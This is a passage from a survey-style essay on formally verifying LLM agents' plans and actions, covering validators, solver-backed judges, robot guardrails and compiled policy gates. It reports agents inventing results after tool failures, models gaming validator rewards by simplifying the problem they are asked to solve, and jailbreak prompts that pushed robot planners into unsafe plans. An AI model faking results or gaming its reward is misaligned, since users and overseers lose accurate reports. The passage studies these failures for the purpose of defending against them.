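The argument for a guarantee holds even if models are good at planning. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that a validator tests whatever the model writes, so it keeps invalid plans from being carried out however often the model produces them. If 99% of an agent's plans are valid and it makes 1,000 a day, ten are still invalid, and you can't tell from the success rate which ones. Corrêa and colleagues, whose experiments did most to overturn the claim that models can't plan, still ran VAL on every plan and discarded those that failed.

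Better models still break rules. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of customer-service runs that violated a requirement from 52% to 20%. A company that needs to rule out certain actions therefore can't rely on a better model to do so.

The argument against language-model judges is now weaker. With the right prompt, Google DeepMind's self-checking performed nearly as well as VAL on small problems. But where a domain model exists, even a good judge adds little to the validator on what the model covers. Where no domain model exists, even the original design allowed language models to act as critics. The main remaining question is how much weight to give their verdicts.

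Better planning may also change which check catches more faults. Suppose a better planner reduces the faults visible to the validator in the 1,000-plan example from 120 to 10 but still makes the 80 faults outside the domain model. The validator then catches 10 faults instead of 120, while the judge still catches 60 that the validator can't. It is an open question whether real agents' faults are shifting in this way. If they are, people will need to spend less effort on preconditions and more on judges, reviewers and wider domain models.

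Some recent systems run the validator earlier. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses one to intervene while a robot's planner is still generating its answer and to report the first step that fails.

All these methods work best if the agent commits to a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models and found that the best system that planned everything in advance solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent that acted step by step solved 40%. They also prove that, given enough calls, the step-by-step agents would have done at least as well by writing a full plan first and then following it. Asking for the plan up front may therefore help the agent as well as the validator.

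### Using a validator's verdicts in training

A validator's result can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training then doesn't require a worked solution to every problem, because the validator can check a plan without comparing it to a known solution.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this on an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their examples came from ten planning-competition domains. The model first learned from worked solutions, because without this head start it produced valid plans too rarely for the reward to teach it anything. It then wrote several plans for each problem, and VAL's verdict determined the reward:

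| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | +1 |
| Plan that can be carried out but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| Plan with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |

On new problems from the same ten domains, 78.1% of the resulting model's plans were valid. The best model trained only on worked solutions reached 82.9%, but it used a more favourable notation. When a model trained only on worked solutions used the same notation as the reward-trained model, it reached 72.2%. The reward method needed fewer passes through the data, but each pass took roughly five times as long.

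On 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains, every version of the model scored zero. Its plans mostly had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned how to use actions but not how to pursue a new goal. The experiment covered only one small model and ten domains, and frontier models clearly do better in domains with unfamiliar names. Still, a high score from a model trained with a validator may be a poor guide to how it will do in domains it wasn't trained on.

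The reward scheme also gives a model that can't find a valid plan a slight incentive to write a garbled one, because a garbled plan earns 0 while a readable plan with one unmet precondition loses 0.1.

A more serious problem arises when the model being trained also writes the domain model, because it can then earn the reward by making the planning problem easier, for example by leaving out half of the goal. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that turned English descriptions into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve. When training rewarded only the planner's success, the planner solved 39.8% of the tasks, but 35.7% of those solutions solved a different problem from the one described in English.

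Their remedy gives one model three roles. The Actor writes the PDDL. The Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed, and its score forms part of the Actor's reward. If the planner fails, the Editor uses the error report to repair the PDDL up to five times, with a small penalty for each repair. The Judge is trained on the planner's actual results, so its scores stay based on outcomes that a program has checked.

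With all three roles, the planner solved 70.8% of the tasks, and 6.4% of those solutions were for the wrong problem. So 66.3% of the tasks were both solved and faithful to the original description, compared with 25.6% when the planner's success was the only reward.

The Judge helps with faithfulness even though it was trained to predict the planner's success, and a distorted problem that the planner can solve counts as a success. It gave faithful versions higher scores on average. Given one faithful and one unfaithful version that the planner had solved, it would rank the faithful one higher about 89% of the time. The reason isn't obvious, but perhaps distorted versions tend to resemble those that fail.

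Although sharing one model among the roles seems to go against the advice to keep a judge independent, Zhang and colleagues argue that it limits cheating, since most changes that would help the Actor exploit the reward would also affect the Judge and the Editor. In their test on Mystery Blocksworld, the shared model solved 71% of the problems, while three separate models solved none. The version with no Judge also solved none, but another of their tables lists 13% faithful solutions for a version without the Judge in the same domain, so the comparison needs repeating.

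Using an uncalibrated judge as a source of rewards can harm training. The judge in *PROBE* that flagged far too many violations also contributed to a training reward. Even a much better judge becomes less useful for vetting plans if the agent has been trained against it, because training tends to remove the faults the judge detects and leave the ones it misses. In the 1,000-plan example, this would raise the judge's miss rate on faults outside the domain model, which the validator can't catch.

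## Can a language model turn a plan into something a solver can check?

A validator needs formal input, but language-model agents usually plan in English. One response is to have a language model translate the plan and leave the verdict to a solver or model checker. The solver's part is reliable, but its verdict applies only to what the language model gave it. In the database migration described earlier, a mistake could enter in several places:

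- **The plan.** The agent writes "take a snapshot of the web server", and the translator turns this into the action "back up". The formal plan now includes a database backup, but the real one doesn't.
- **A rule.** "Don't back up until the service has stopped" becomes a formula that only requires both events to happen, in either order.
- **A fact.** Some systems ask a language model questions about the agent's record, such as "is there a backup?" The model may see "backup started" in a log and answer yes, although the backup failed.

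A solver reports an error if the translation breaks the rules of the formal language, but these three mistakes are all grammatical. Dantas and colleagues consider this the field's bottleneck, because language models' translations usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning.

### Translating plans for a model checker

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested this approach at J.P. Morgan. They used problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, that describe a situation, a goal and a plan in English. A language model saw one worked example and then translated each problem for NuSMV, a model checker:

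1. Each fact becomes a yes-or-no variable.
2. The starting situation sets the initial values.
3. Each action becomes a conditional update: if its preconditions hold, its effects change the variables.
4. A "stage" variable counts through the plan so that the actions happen in order.
5. The goal becomes the temporal-logic rule ◇goal, which means that the goal is true at some point.

NuSMV then looked for a violation of the rule. If it couldn't parse the file, the plan counted as undecided. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly, without NuSMV. The last two columns below follow from the published precision and recall. Like the accuracy figures, they leave out undecided plans.

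| Model and method | Undecided | Accuracy | Faulty plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If undecided plans count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV reached the right verdict on 89% of all the plans and GPT-4o on 34%.

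GPT-4o and GPT-5 both judged plans more accurately on their own than when they translated them for the model checker NuSMV. The difference is alarming for GPT-4o, which accepted 3% of the faulty plans when it judged them itself and 40% when it used NuSMV. Most likely, NuSMV correctly checked the files GPT-4o wrote, but those files didn't describe the plans. GPT-5 lost much less accuracy with NuSMV, but took three times as long.

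Translation may still be useful despite these results. GPT-5 could evidently follow these plans without help, and Dantas and colleagues warn that models may have seen benchmark tasks during training. On longer plans, a judge may accumulate mistakes where NuSMV would not, but the experiment didn't test this. Translation also produces a file that someone can inspect and run again.

Someone should inspect the translated file, because a correct verdict can come from a faulty translation. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's state model passed the check without fully reflecting the plan, though they don't report how many. The accuracy figures can't reveal such cases because they measure only whether the verdicts match the labels. One easy test is to delete an essential step from the English plan, translate it again and see whether the verdict changes.

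Two kinds of faulty plan can also pass even if the language model follows the recipe perfectly. First, step 3, like Bylander's definition of a valid plan, allows a plan to continue after an impossible action. An agent could attempt the migration before making a backup, then do everything in the right order, and its plan would still pass. Second, ◇goal requires the goal to be true at some point, but not necessarily at the end, so a plan that gets the service running on the new schema and then stops it would pass too. GPT-5's translations let through very few faulty plans, so either the benchmark contains few plans like these or GPT-5 added the missing conditions on its own.

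### Small questions about a finished trip

In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the language model only has to break a request into rules and answer factual questions about what the agent did, which is a smaller job than describing a whole world of states and actions. FormalJudge then writes the rules and answers in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the solver Z3 determines whether the answers satisfy the rules.

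In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on March 15 and lands on March 16. It also books a hotel for three nights from March 15, for $300. FormalJudge extracts five facts:

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Has a flight | yes |
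| Total cost | $750 |
| Budget | $800 |
| Arrival | March 16 |
| Hotel check-in | March 15 |

It then tests two rules:

- total cost ≤ budget
- has a flight → check-in ≥ arrival

The trip satisfies the first rule because 750 ≤ 800, but it breaks the second because March 15 is before March 16. Both rules must hold, so the verdict is "unsafe". A judge that reads the whole record at once might well miss the one-day difference.

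But one wrong fact can reverse the verdict. If the language model mistook the departure date for the arrival date, both dates would be March 15 and the trip would pass.

The example also contains a mistranslated rule. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formula uses "≥" instead of "=", so it also allows any later day. If the agent had booked the hotel from March 18, Z3 would have confirmed that the trip obeyed both rules, even though the traveller would have had no hotel for the first two nights.

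So the proof covers only the step from the facts and rules to the verdict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and report that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from breaking down the request or extracting the facts.

FormalJudge also judges completed records, not plans. In the example, the arrival date comes from the booking tool's reply, which the agent receives only after buying the ticket. To check the trip in advance, the agent would have to look up the flight times and prices and include them in its plan.

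### How much better is FormalJudge than an ordinary judge?

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with five kinds of language-model judge: a plain one, one that reasons step by step, one with labelled examples, one that receives a neatly structured record, and one that writes its own checks in Python. Claude Opus 4.5 was the underlying model each time. These are the average accuracies across seven agents:

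| Benchmark | Plain judge | Structured record | Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe tool use) | 59.9% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (orders and travel bookings) | 66.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (invented results) | 65.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges. The improvement calculated from its detailed results is 17.7 percentage points over the plain judge and 11.3 points over the judge that writes Python.

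These figures measure agreement with other language models more than correctness. According to the main text, the ground truth was a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If all three miss the same error, a judge that catches it loses points. One of these three models also powered every judge in the table.

The appendices describe the labels differently. Claude Opus 4.5 alone labeled VitaBench, so the scores there partly measure how often Claude agrees with itself. Most Agent-SafetyBench labels came from the benchmark's own annotations, and the three models voted only on ambiguous cases.

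The Deceivers labels are the most independent, because they follow from how Zhou and colleagues set up the tasks. They broke the agent's tools on purpose and expected a run to count as deceptive if the agent produced a substantial answer without admitting the problem. But one of FormalJudge's formulas for deception is almost the same as this definition:

tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬disclosed

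The plain judge had no set definition of "honest" or "deceptive", so some of the 28-point difference on this benchmark may come from having the definition rather than from formal proof.

The solver probably contributes little to the accuracy, because once the language model has answered every question, an ordinary program could combine the answers equally well with a few comparisons. The inputs are the facts of a single record, so there is only one case to check. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny is more rigorous than Python because a proof can cover all possible inputs, while a script checks one case, but that advantage doesn't apply here. A fairer test would give the same questions and rules to a short Python program, whereas the Python judge in the accuracy comparison had to come up with its own checks. In the VitaBench tests, a language model made the final judgment by combining the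 result of the Dafny check with that of a separate model's reading.

Good questions can make up for a weak judge, however. As the size of the Qwen 2.5 agents being judged increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, ordinary judges' accuracy at detecting their deception fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when the 7-billion-parameter model answered the questions. A small model can apparently tell whether a tool returned an error, even when a larger agent's report would fool it.

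FormalJudge's feedback can also help an agent correct itself. After each attempt on Agent-SafetyBench, the agent received the Dafny rules, a list of those it had broken and an explanation before trying again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, and the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 30.8% to 49.4%. Opus reached only 85.5% with feedback from a judge that reasoned step by step, and its score fell with feedback from a plain judge.

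There are two reasons for some caution about the 99.8% figure. First, the agent saw the rules, so it could revise its answer to satisfy them without making it safer in ways they didn't cover. Second, another language model, ShieldAgent, made the final decision on whether each attempt passed. ShieldAgent may have been right nearly every time, but Z3 didn't prove that 99.8% of the responses were safe.

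### Rules that depend on what a robot sees

For robots, much of the difficulty is that a general rule such as "don't harm anyone" means something different in every room. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model to work out what such rules mean in the robot's current surroundings. Their system, RoboGuard, takes three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm people, and avoid hazardous areas. It works as follows:

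1. The robot builds a map of the regions and objects around it.
2. A language model reads the map, the general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. It never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't talk it into making an exception.
3. For each general rule, the model writes specific ones in temporal logic. If region 1 is a construction site, it might write □¬goto(region 1), "never go to region 1".
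4. A program turns these rules into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads the plan. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and keeps only the safety rules.

In one test, a user told a robot to drive into a person. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, the language model wrote a rule against driving to that spot, and the automaton enforced it. Nobody could have written this rule beforehand, because nobody knew where the person would be. But RoboGuard can't protect a person the robot's sensors miss.

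Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. Prompts designed to get around the planner's safeguards led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacking program could also see RoboGuard's map and rules, it succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but each setting had only ten.

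The paper proves that RoboGuard never lets through a plan that breaks the generated rules. The remaining failures therefore came from missing or mistaken rules. To write the right rules, the language model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon. When it wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in a simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

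This is the best evidence that a language model can supply context for a formal check to enforce. The experiments don't show how much the formal check adds, because they included no comparison with an ordinary judge equally shielded from the user's request.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets the person who made the request check the translated rules. In one scenario, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to a therapy room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 extracts the rules from the user's description, translates them into temporal logic, and then translates them back into English. The user ticks the correct ones. The model checker PRISM tests GPT-4's plan against these rules, and VeriPlan reports any violations to the user and to GPT-4, which gets up to three attempts.

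Translating the rules back into English lets people without any training in logic catch a misunderstanding, but the English may be right when the formula is wrong. One of the examples that VeriPlan's translator works from is a robot that should clean until it has finished or its battery has run out. The published formula has a stray "not":

□(cleaning U (complete ∨ ¬battery dead))

As long as the battery has some charge, the condition after "until" is already true, so a robot that never cleans satisfies the formula. Someone who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object. A language model also produces the formal version of the plan, and users don't get to confirm that either.

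Users can set how strictly VeriPlan should treat each rule. VeriPlan checks a random sample of the rules, and less strict rules are less likely to be included. One participant chose a strictness of 70% for the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor. A plan that breaks this rule could pass because VeriPlan didn't check the rule that time.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, who rated it higher than a language model alone on performance, usefulness and satisfaction. The researchers didn't measure how many of the plans were correct. When using a version without the step for confirming rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they couldn't correct the translations. This suggests that people value being able to correct the rules, but it isn't evidence that they spot most of the mistakes.

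### Formal notation without a formal check

Some systems use logical notation but still rely on a language model to judge the plan. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a model translates a household task into temporal logic, and a program checks only that the formula has valid syntax. A language model then reads the plan a few steps at a time and decides which steps to move, remove or add.

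The paper's example formula shows how little a syntax check can catch. The task "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes:

◇heat water ∧ ◇add tea ∧ ◇serve

This requires each step to happen at some point, but in any order, so serving the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. When Grigorev and colleagues removed the translation step, the average number of ordering errors per plan rose only from 9.47 to 9.80. When they removed the language model's review, it rose to 16.48, so nearly all the benefit came from that review.

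*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) writes safety criteria as logical formulas in a prompt, and a language model works through them to decide whether a robot should accept a request. On 621 requests, three models using this prompt accepted 6% to 8% of the unsafe requests, compared with 61% to 86% with an ordinary prompt. But they also accepted only 57% to 71% of the safe requests, compared with all of them with the ordinary prompt. No solver was involved, so the verdicts had no formal guarantee.

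### Which questions should the model answer?

Splitting a judgment into small questions helps most when a polished result distracts from a simple fault. In one FormalJudge test, an agent had to summarise a document on media ethics. The file-reading tool failed, but the agent wrote a convincing policy memo as if it had read the document. The plain judge rated this as honest, and so did the judge that reasoned step by step, whose reasoning focused on the quality of the memo. FormalJudge split the judgment into whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had given a substantial answer and whether it had disclosed the problem. The answers were yes, yes and no, which made it obvious that the agent had been dishonest.

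The small questions have to be much easier than the large one, because their errors add up, as they do when a judge checks a long plan step by step. Not every wrong answer changes the verdict, but each extra question should be worth the added risk of error. When the record contains a date or a price in a fixed format, a program can read it without a language model, as FormalJudge does.

Some questions are harder to answer than they look. "Did the agent disclose any problem?" is easy to answer if the agent apologised for a missing file, but harder if it wrote that its figures were "based on the available information". The agent's wording can still influence the model that answers such questions, although persuasion has no effect on the solver itself.

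The questions can also leave out what matters, even when they are easy and answered accurately. In another FormalJudge case, a user asked an agent to send a list of customers to an outside marketing agency. The agent sent it and only then pointed out that it contained names, email addresses and phone numbers. FormalJudge rightly flagged this, because the agent had shared personal data without first warning the user and asking for confirmation. A less careful judge might have given the agent credit for the late warning.

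But suppose the agent had warned the user first and the user had said yes. The record would then satisfy the rule, whether or not the customers had agreed to let the company share their details. None of the questions covers the customers' consent, and Z3 can't detect a missing question. A person who reviews the questions before the agent acts might notice the omission, or a separate judge could look for harms that the questions don't cover. That judge would have to identify consent as an issue without any prompting, since neither the request nor the agent's record mentions it.

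## What does it cost to write the domain model and the rules?

A formal check needs files that someone has to write first. In the database migration example, these files contained only five facts, four actions, a starting state, a goal and one rule about the order of events. Most agents need far more. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) report in *MANTRA* that the current version of the τ-bench shop has 16 tools and a policy of about 1,160 words. They also built 148 tools to go with an airline cabin safety manual of about 16,600 words.

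Someone has to write the actions, the goal and the rules, and also choose the objects and facts that describe the agent's world. A program can often read the starting state from the live system, but someone must first write the code that turns database fields into facts.

Few people can write the domain model and the rules alone, because it takes knowledge of both a planning language and the business. A planning specialist may not know that the shop locks an order after one change, and the shop's manager probably can't read PDDL. A single expert may also misread the request and write flawless PDDL for something the user didn't want. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help managing new books. One expert might take this to mean putting them on any free shelf, and another might take it to mean sorting them by category.

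### How much work do people have to do?

In 2023, Guan and colleagues had a language model draft domain models. According to Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, an expert needed 59 iterations to fix the errors in one of them.

First drafts are now very cheap. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) spent about $2 on model calls to turn the τ-bench telecom policy into executable checks. NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, compiles a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. For the airline policy, this took 40 calls to a model on their own hardware, or $1.02 worth of calls to a frontier model.

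These prices leave out most of the human work. In Bhat and colleagues' study, a person compared all 20 telecom rules with their formal versions and found no mismatches. Yu and colleagues first had to prepare the 34 conditions their rules can use. Neither group reports how many hours this work took.

### A model that runs can still be wrong

Suppose a language model writes the migration domain and omits the precondition that a backup must exist before migrating. The file has valid syntax, and a planner quickly finds a plan that stops the service, migrates, and starts the service again. Neither the parser nor the planner reports an error. Leaving out a precondition can only make a problem easier to solve, so finding a plan is weak evidence that the domain model is correct.

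The Planetarium benchmark (2024) tests for this kind of error. It has about 145,000 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL files, and a program that checks whether a translation is equivalent to the reference version. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

Later results suggest a large improvement, at least for well-defined puzzles. In the experiments by La Malfa and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4 wrote PDDL for a planner, repaired it using a validator's logs, and solved 90% to 100% of the problems in each of four sets. It could hardly have done so if most of its translations had the wrong meaning. On a trip-planning task where the traveller can move between cities only by direct flight, GPT-5.4 solved 3.3% of the problems with PDDL. Translation may not be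 the only obstacle there, since it solved only 5.3% without PDDL.

These figures measure finished plans, and none repeats the Planetarium test, so they can't show how much the 24.8% has changed. Puzzles also tend to state their rules in full, which company policies rarely do. Yu and colleagues report that when a language model wrote safety rules for embodied agents, such as household robots, in an earlier system called AgentSpec, the rules had a precision of about 96% but a recall of only 71%. Nearly everything the rules flagged was a real problem, but they missed more than a quarter of the problems.

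### What a planner's error messages can repair

Many systems try to fix a faulty translation by running it. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a validator first looks for errors in syntax, types and names. If it finds none, a planner tries to solve the problem. The language model receives any error report, makes a small edit and tries again, up to five times. The loop stops when the planner finds a plan.

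Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem in which the model left out a connection between two locations. The planner finds no route, the report points to the gap, and the model adds the missing connection. But if the model had added a road that doesn't exist, the planner would have found a plan and the loop would have stopped with the error still in the file. The loop could even introduce this error, because when a parcel really can't reach its destination, adding a nonexistent road is one way to make the planner succeed.

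Jiang and colleagues tested the loop on four small open models that they had already trained to write PDDL. The overlap in the last column is the average share of facts that a translation has in common with the reference version.

| Model | Valid syntax, before and after repair | Planner succeeds on valid files | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% → 84.9% | 80.1% → 80.7% | 82.5% → 82.8% |
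| Qwen3 8B | 82.1% → 82.7% | 77.2% → 78.9% | 81.2% → 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 88.7% → 90.2% | 54.6% → 58.3% | 55.2% → 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9% → 79.0% | 29.7% → 37.6% | 29.2% → 31.5% |

In three of the four models, the planner's success rate rose by more than the share of valid files, so syntax was not always the easiest thing to fix. But invalid syntax and planner failures both produce an error message, while a wrong fact in a solvable file doesn't. For every model, the overlap with the reference improved less than the planner's success rate, and for Qwen3 it fell slightly. Overlap is only a rough measure of meaning, because adding one crucial fact to a long file hardly changes it. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that more than a third of the solutions were for the wrong problem when training rewarded only the planner's success.

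### Compiling a company's policy with NOMOS

Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a program enforces rules exactly as a language model wrote them. Their employer, Corners Co., has not released the NOMOS software, but they have published every rule it enforced in their tests.

A NOMOS rule combines a condition, a list of tools and the policy sentence it came from. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights while the condition "cabin is basic economy" holds. People write the available conditions and a small program to evaluate each one. They also write two tables, which state what tools can change each condition and what inputs it reads. The rest is automatic:

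1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches the clauses to conditions and tools. It does this five times.
3. A program repairs or rejects rules that can't work, then drops any that only a minority of the five attempts produced.
4. The remaining rules go into a gate, a runtime monitor that checks each tool call. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a tool by claiming that the customer has agreed.

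The need for the third step is clearest in the shop, where the policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so an agent following it could never have helped anyone. NOMOS repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the list of blocked tools.

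Other candidate rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status, or referred to a tool input that doesn't exist. Some airline rules required authentication first, although the airline has no tool for it. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%) because of structural defects like these. Many candidates were duplicates from the five attempts, and the final sets had 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop.

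Yu and colleagues also processed a separate batch of candidates with all of these checks turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules couldn't work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

The structural checks need no solver, because they only compare the names of the tools on a rule's list, the inputs those tools accept, and the tools that can change the condition. They examine one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules block each other's tools and halt the agent. They also can't detect when a condition differs in meaning from the clause.

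To catch rules that run but forbid the wrong thing, Yu and colleagues replay them over old transcripts of an agent that ran without them. NOMOS flags a rule if it would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations. For instance, the telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. On replay, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls, so only its use on payment requests needed fixing.

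Replay missed a subtler mistake in the basic economy rule. The airline lets basic economy passengers pay to change cabins on the same flights, but the rule blocks every use of the flight-changing tool, including for cabin changes. In a sample of refusals from otherwise successful conversations, all 15 that came from this rule were for cabin changes alone, and at least four of them blocked something the policy allows.

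Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open model. The table counts the agent's calls to tools that change data.

| Domain | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The gate refused 226 attempts by the airline agent, which made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. Even so, the share of conversations that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. In the shop, it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%.

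Much of this depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The figures above assume that the agent needs a new confirmation for each change. If one confirmation can cover several changes the agent has announced, the violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop. The shop's gain in clean completions also shrinks to less than one percentage point.

The hand-written rules contained the same mistake about basic economy upgrades, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it. An audit found that they also failed to cover two kinds of violation in the shop, including refunds to the wrong card. After Yu and colleagues added rules for these, the shop's measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. NOMOS had missed the same two clauses. It had drawn rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in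 the shop policy, and the gate can't enforce a clause that has no rule.

### Stronger ways to check the rules

Translating a policy several times catches random errors, and NOMOS does this with a vote. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated translations by their logic, so two versions can match even if they are written differently. But repetition doesn't catch a misreading that the model makes every time. A vote can also discard the reading the user meant if few of the translations share it. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn therefore keep several readings and rank the resulting plans, so an expert can choose among them at the end.

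Anand and colleagues compare two kinds of description. GPT-5.4 reads a passage from a manual and writes a list of checks for a particular task, such as "look up the stock before assigning a warehouse picker". Separately, it writes a model of what each tool requires and changes. A solver then searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that satisfies one description but breaks the other.

Suppose that in the model of the tools, assigning a picker requires the item to be in stock, while the checks only require the agent to look up the stock level. The solver can return a sequence in which the agent looks up the level, finds no stock and assigns a picker anyway. A language model then chooses which description to correct, and the search repeats, for up to five rounds. A person can settle any conflicts that remain.

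Anand and colleagues use this method to create test cases for agents. Of 703 cases, 297 passed automatically. People inspected all 297 and removed 12. One language model had written both descriptions in each case, but the inspectors found no case where it had invented the same thing in both. In the end, 71% of the cases for the airline policy were kept, but only 26% of those for the cabin-safety manual. Someone creating tests can discard the cases that fail, but a company can't discard a rule because it is hard to translate, so people would have to resolve the remaining conflicts.

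Bhat and colleagues check separately whether the formal specification matches the policy and whether the program that enforces the policy matches the specification. To do the second, they use Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A language model writes the specification, the program and a proof that the program accepts exactly what the specification allows. If the proof fails, the model tries again. Once the proof passes, a person only has to compare the policy with the specification, which is much shorter than the code.

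The proofs reduce inspection work, but the Lean checks were no more effective than Python checks that people had validated. On the telecom tasks, an agent based on Qwen3 30B scored 83.8% with the Lean checks, 87.7% with the Python checks, and 32.2% without any checks.

Tests are another option. Yu and colleagues describe a method by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a language model writes examples that obey or break the policy, then rewrites its code until the code passes tests based on them. The tests are easy to repeat after every change, but they can contain the same misreadings of the policy as the code. A model that misreads the policy as barring all changes for basic economy passengers may well write a test that requires the upgrade to fail.

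People still have to decide whether the rules match the policy. They may find concrete cases easier to judge than formulas. A manager who can't read temporal logic can still look at a refused tool call from an old transcript and say whether the passenger should have got the upgrade.

### When the tools or the policy change

The rules need maintenance even after they work, because they depend on details of the tools that other people may change. If the airline's system stopped reporting the cabin class in the expected form, the basic economy rule would never fire. NOMOS lets a call through when a prohibition is missing a fact, so the agent would carry on and people might not notice. When a precondition is missing a fact, NOMOS blocks the call, which is inconvenient but draws attention to the problem.

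The rules list tools by name, so they wouldn't cover a new tool that changes data until someone added it to the right lists. The shop's confirmation rule already omits the tool that changes a customer's address, and 9 of the 40 violations that remained with the gate were calls to that tool. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a set of rules, but it compares the rules with the tools' inputs only when it compiles the policy. A renamed input could therefore disable a rule without warning.

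Recompiling the whole policy after a change costs a dollar or less, but it may alter rules that nobody meant to touch. Two compilations of the same airline policy produced 10 and 8 rules, and two of the shop policy produced 5 and 4. Editing a single sentence may therefore mean reviewing all the rules again. Replaying old transcripts can help here too, by showing which calls the new rules would treat differently.

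### Clauses that resist formalisation

Some clauses are too vague to translate without choosing a meaning for them. For example, Bhat and colleagues had to guard against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information", which doesn't specify what information is necessary. Their checks were cautious. Safety scores improved, but on tasks that the agent could have completed safely, its helpfulness score fell from 98.2% to 95.4%, and to 89.3% with extra checks based on each request.

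Other clauses concern what the agent says. The shop's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking the customer to confirm it. A program can look for a yes in the customer's reply, but Yu and colleagues left the listing requirement out of their hand-written rules because they considered it impossible to check mechanically.

A clause may also depend on something the customer hasn't said yet. For example, the shop requires the agent to collect every change before calling the tool. NOMOS turned this rule into a condition called "item count mismatch" and attached it only to tools whose inputs include a list of items, but that list doesn't include items the customer hasn't mentioned yet.

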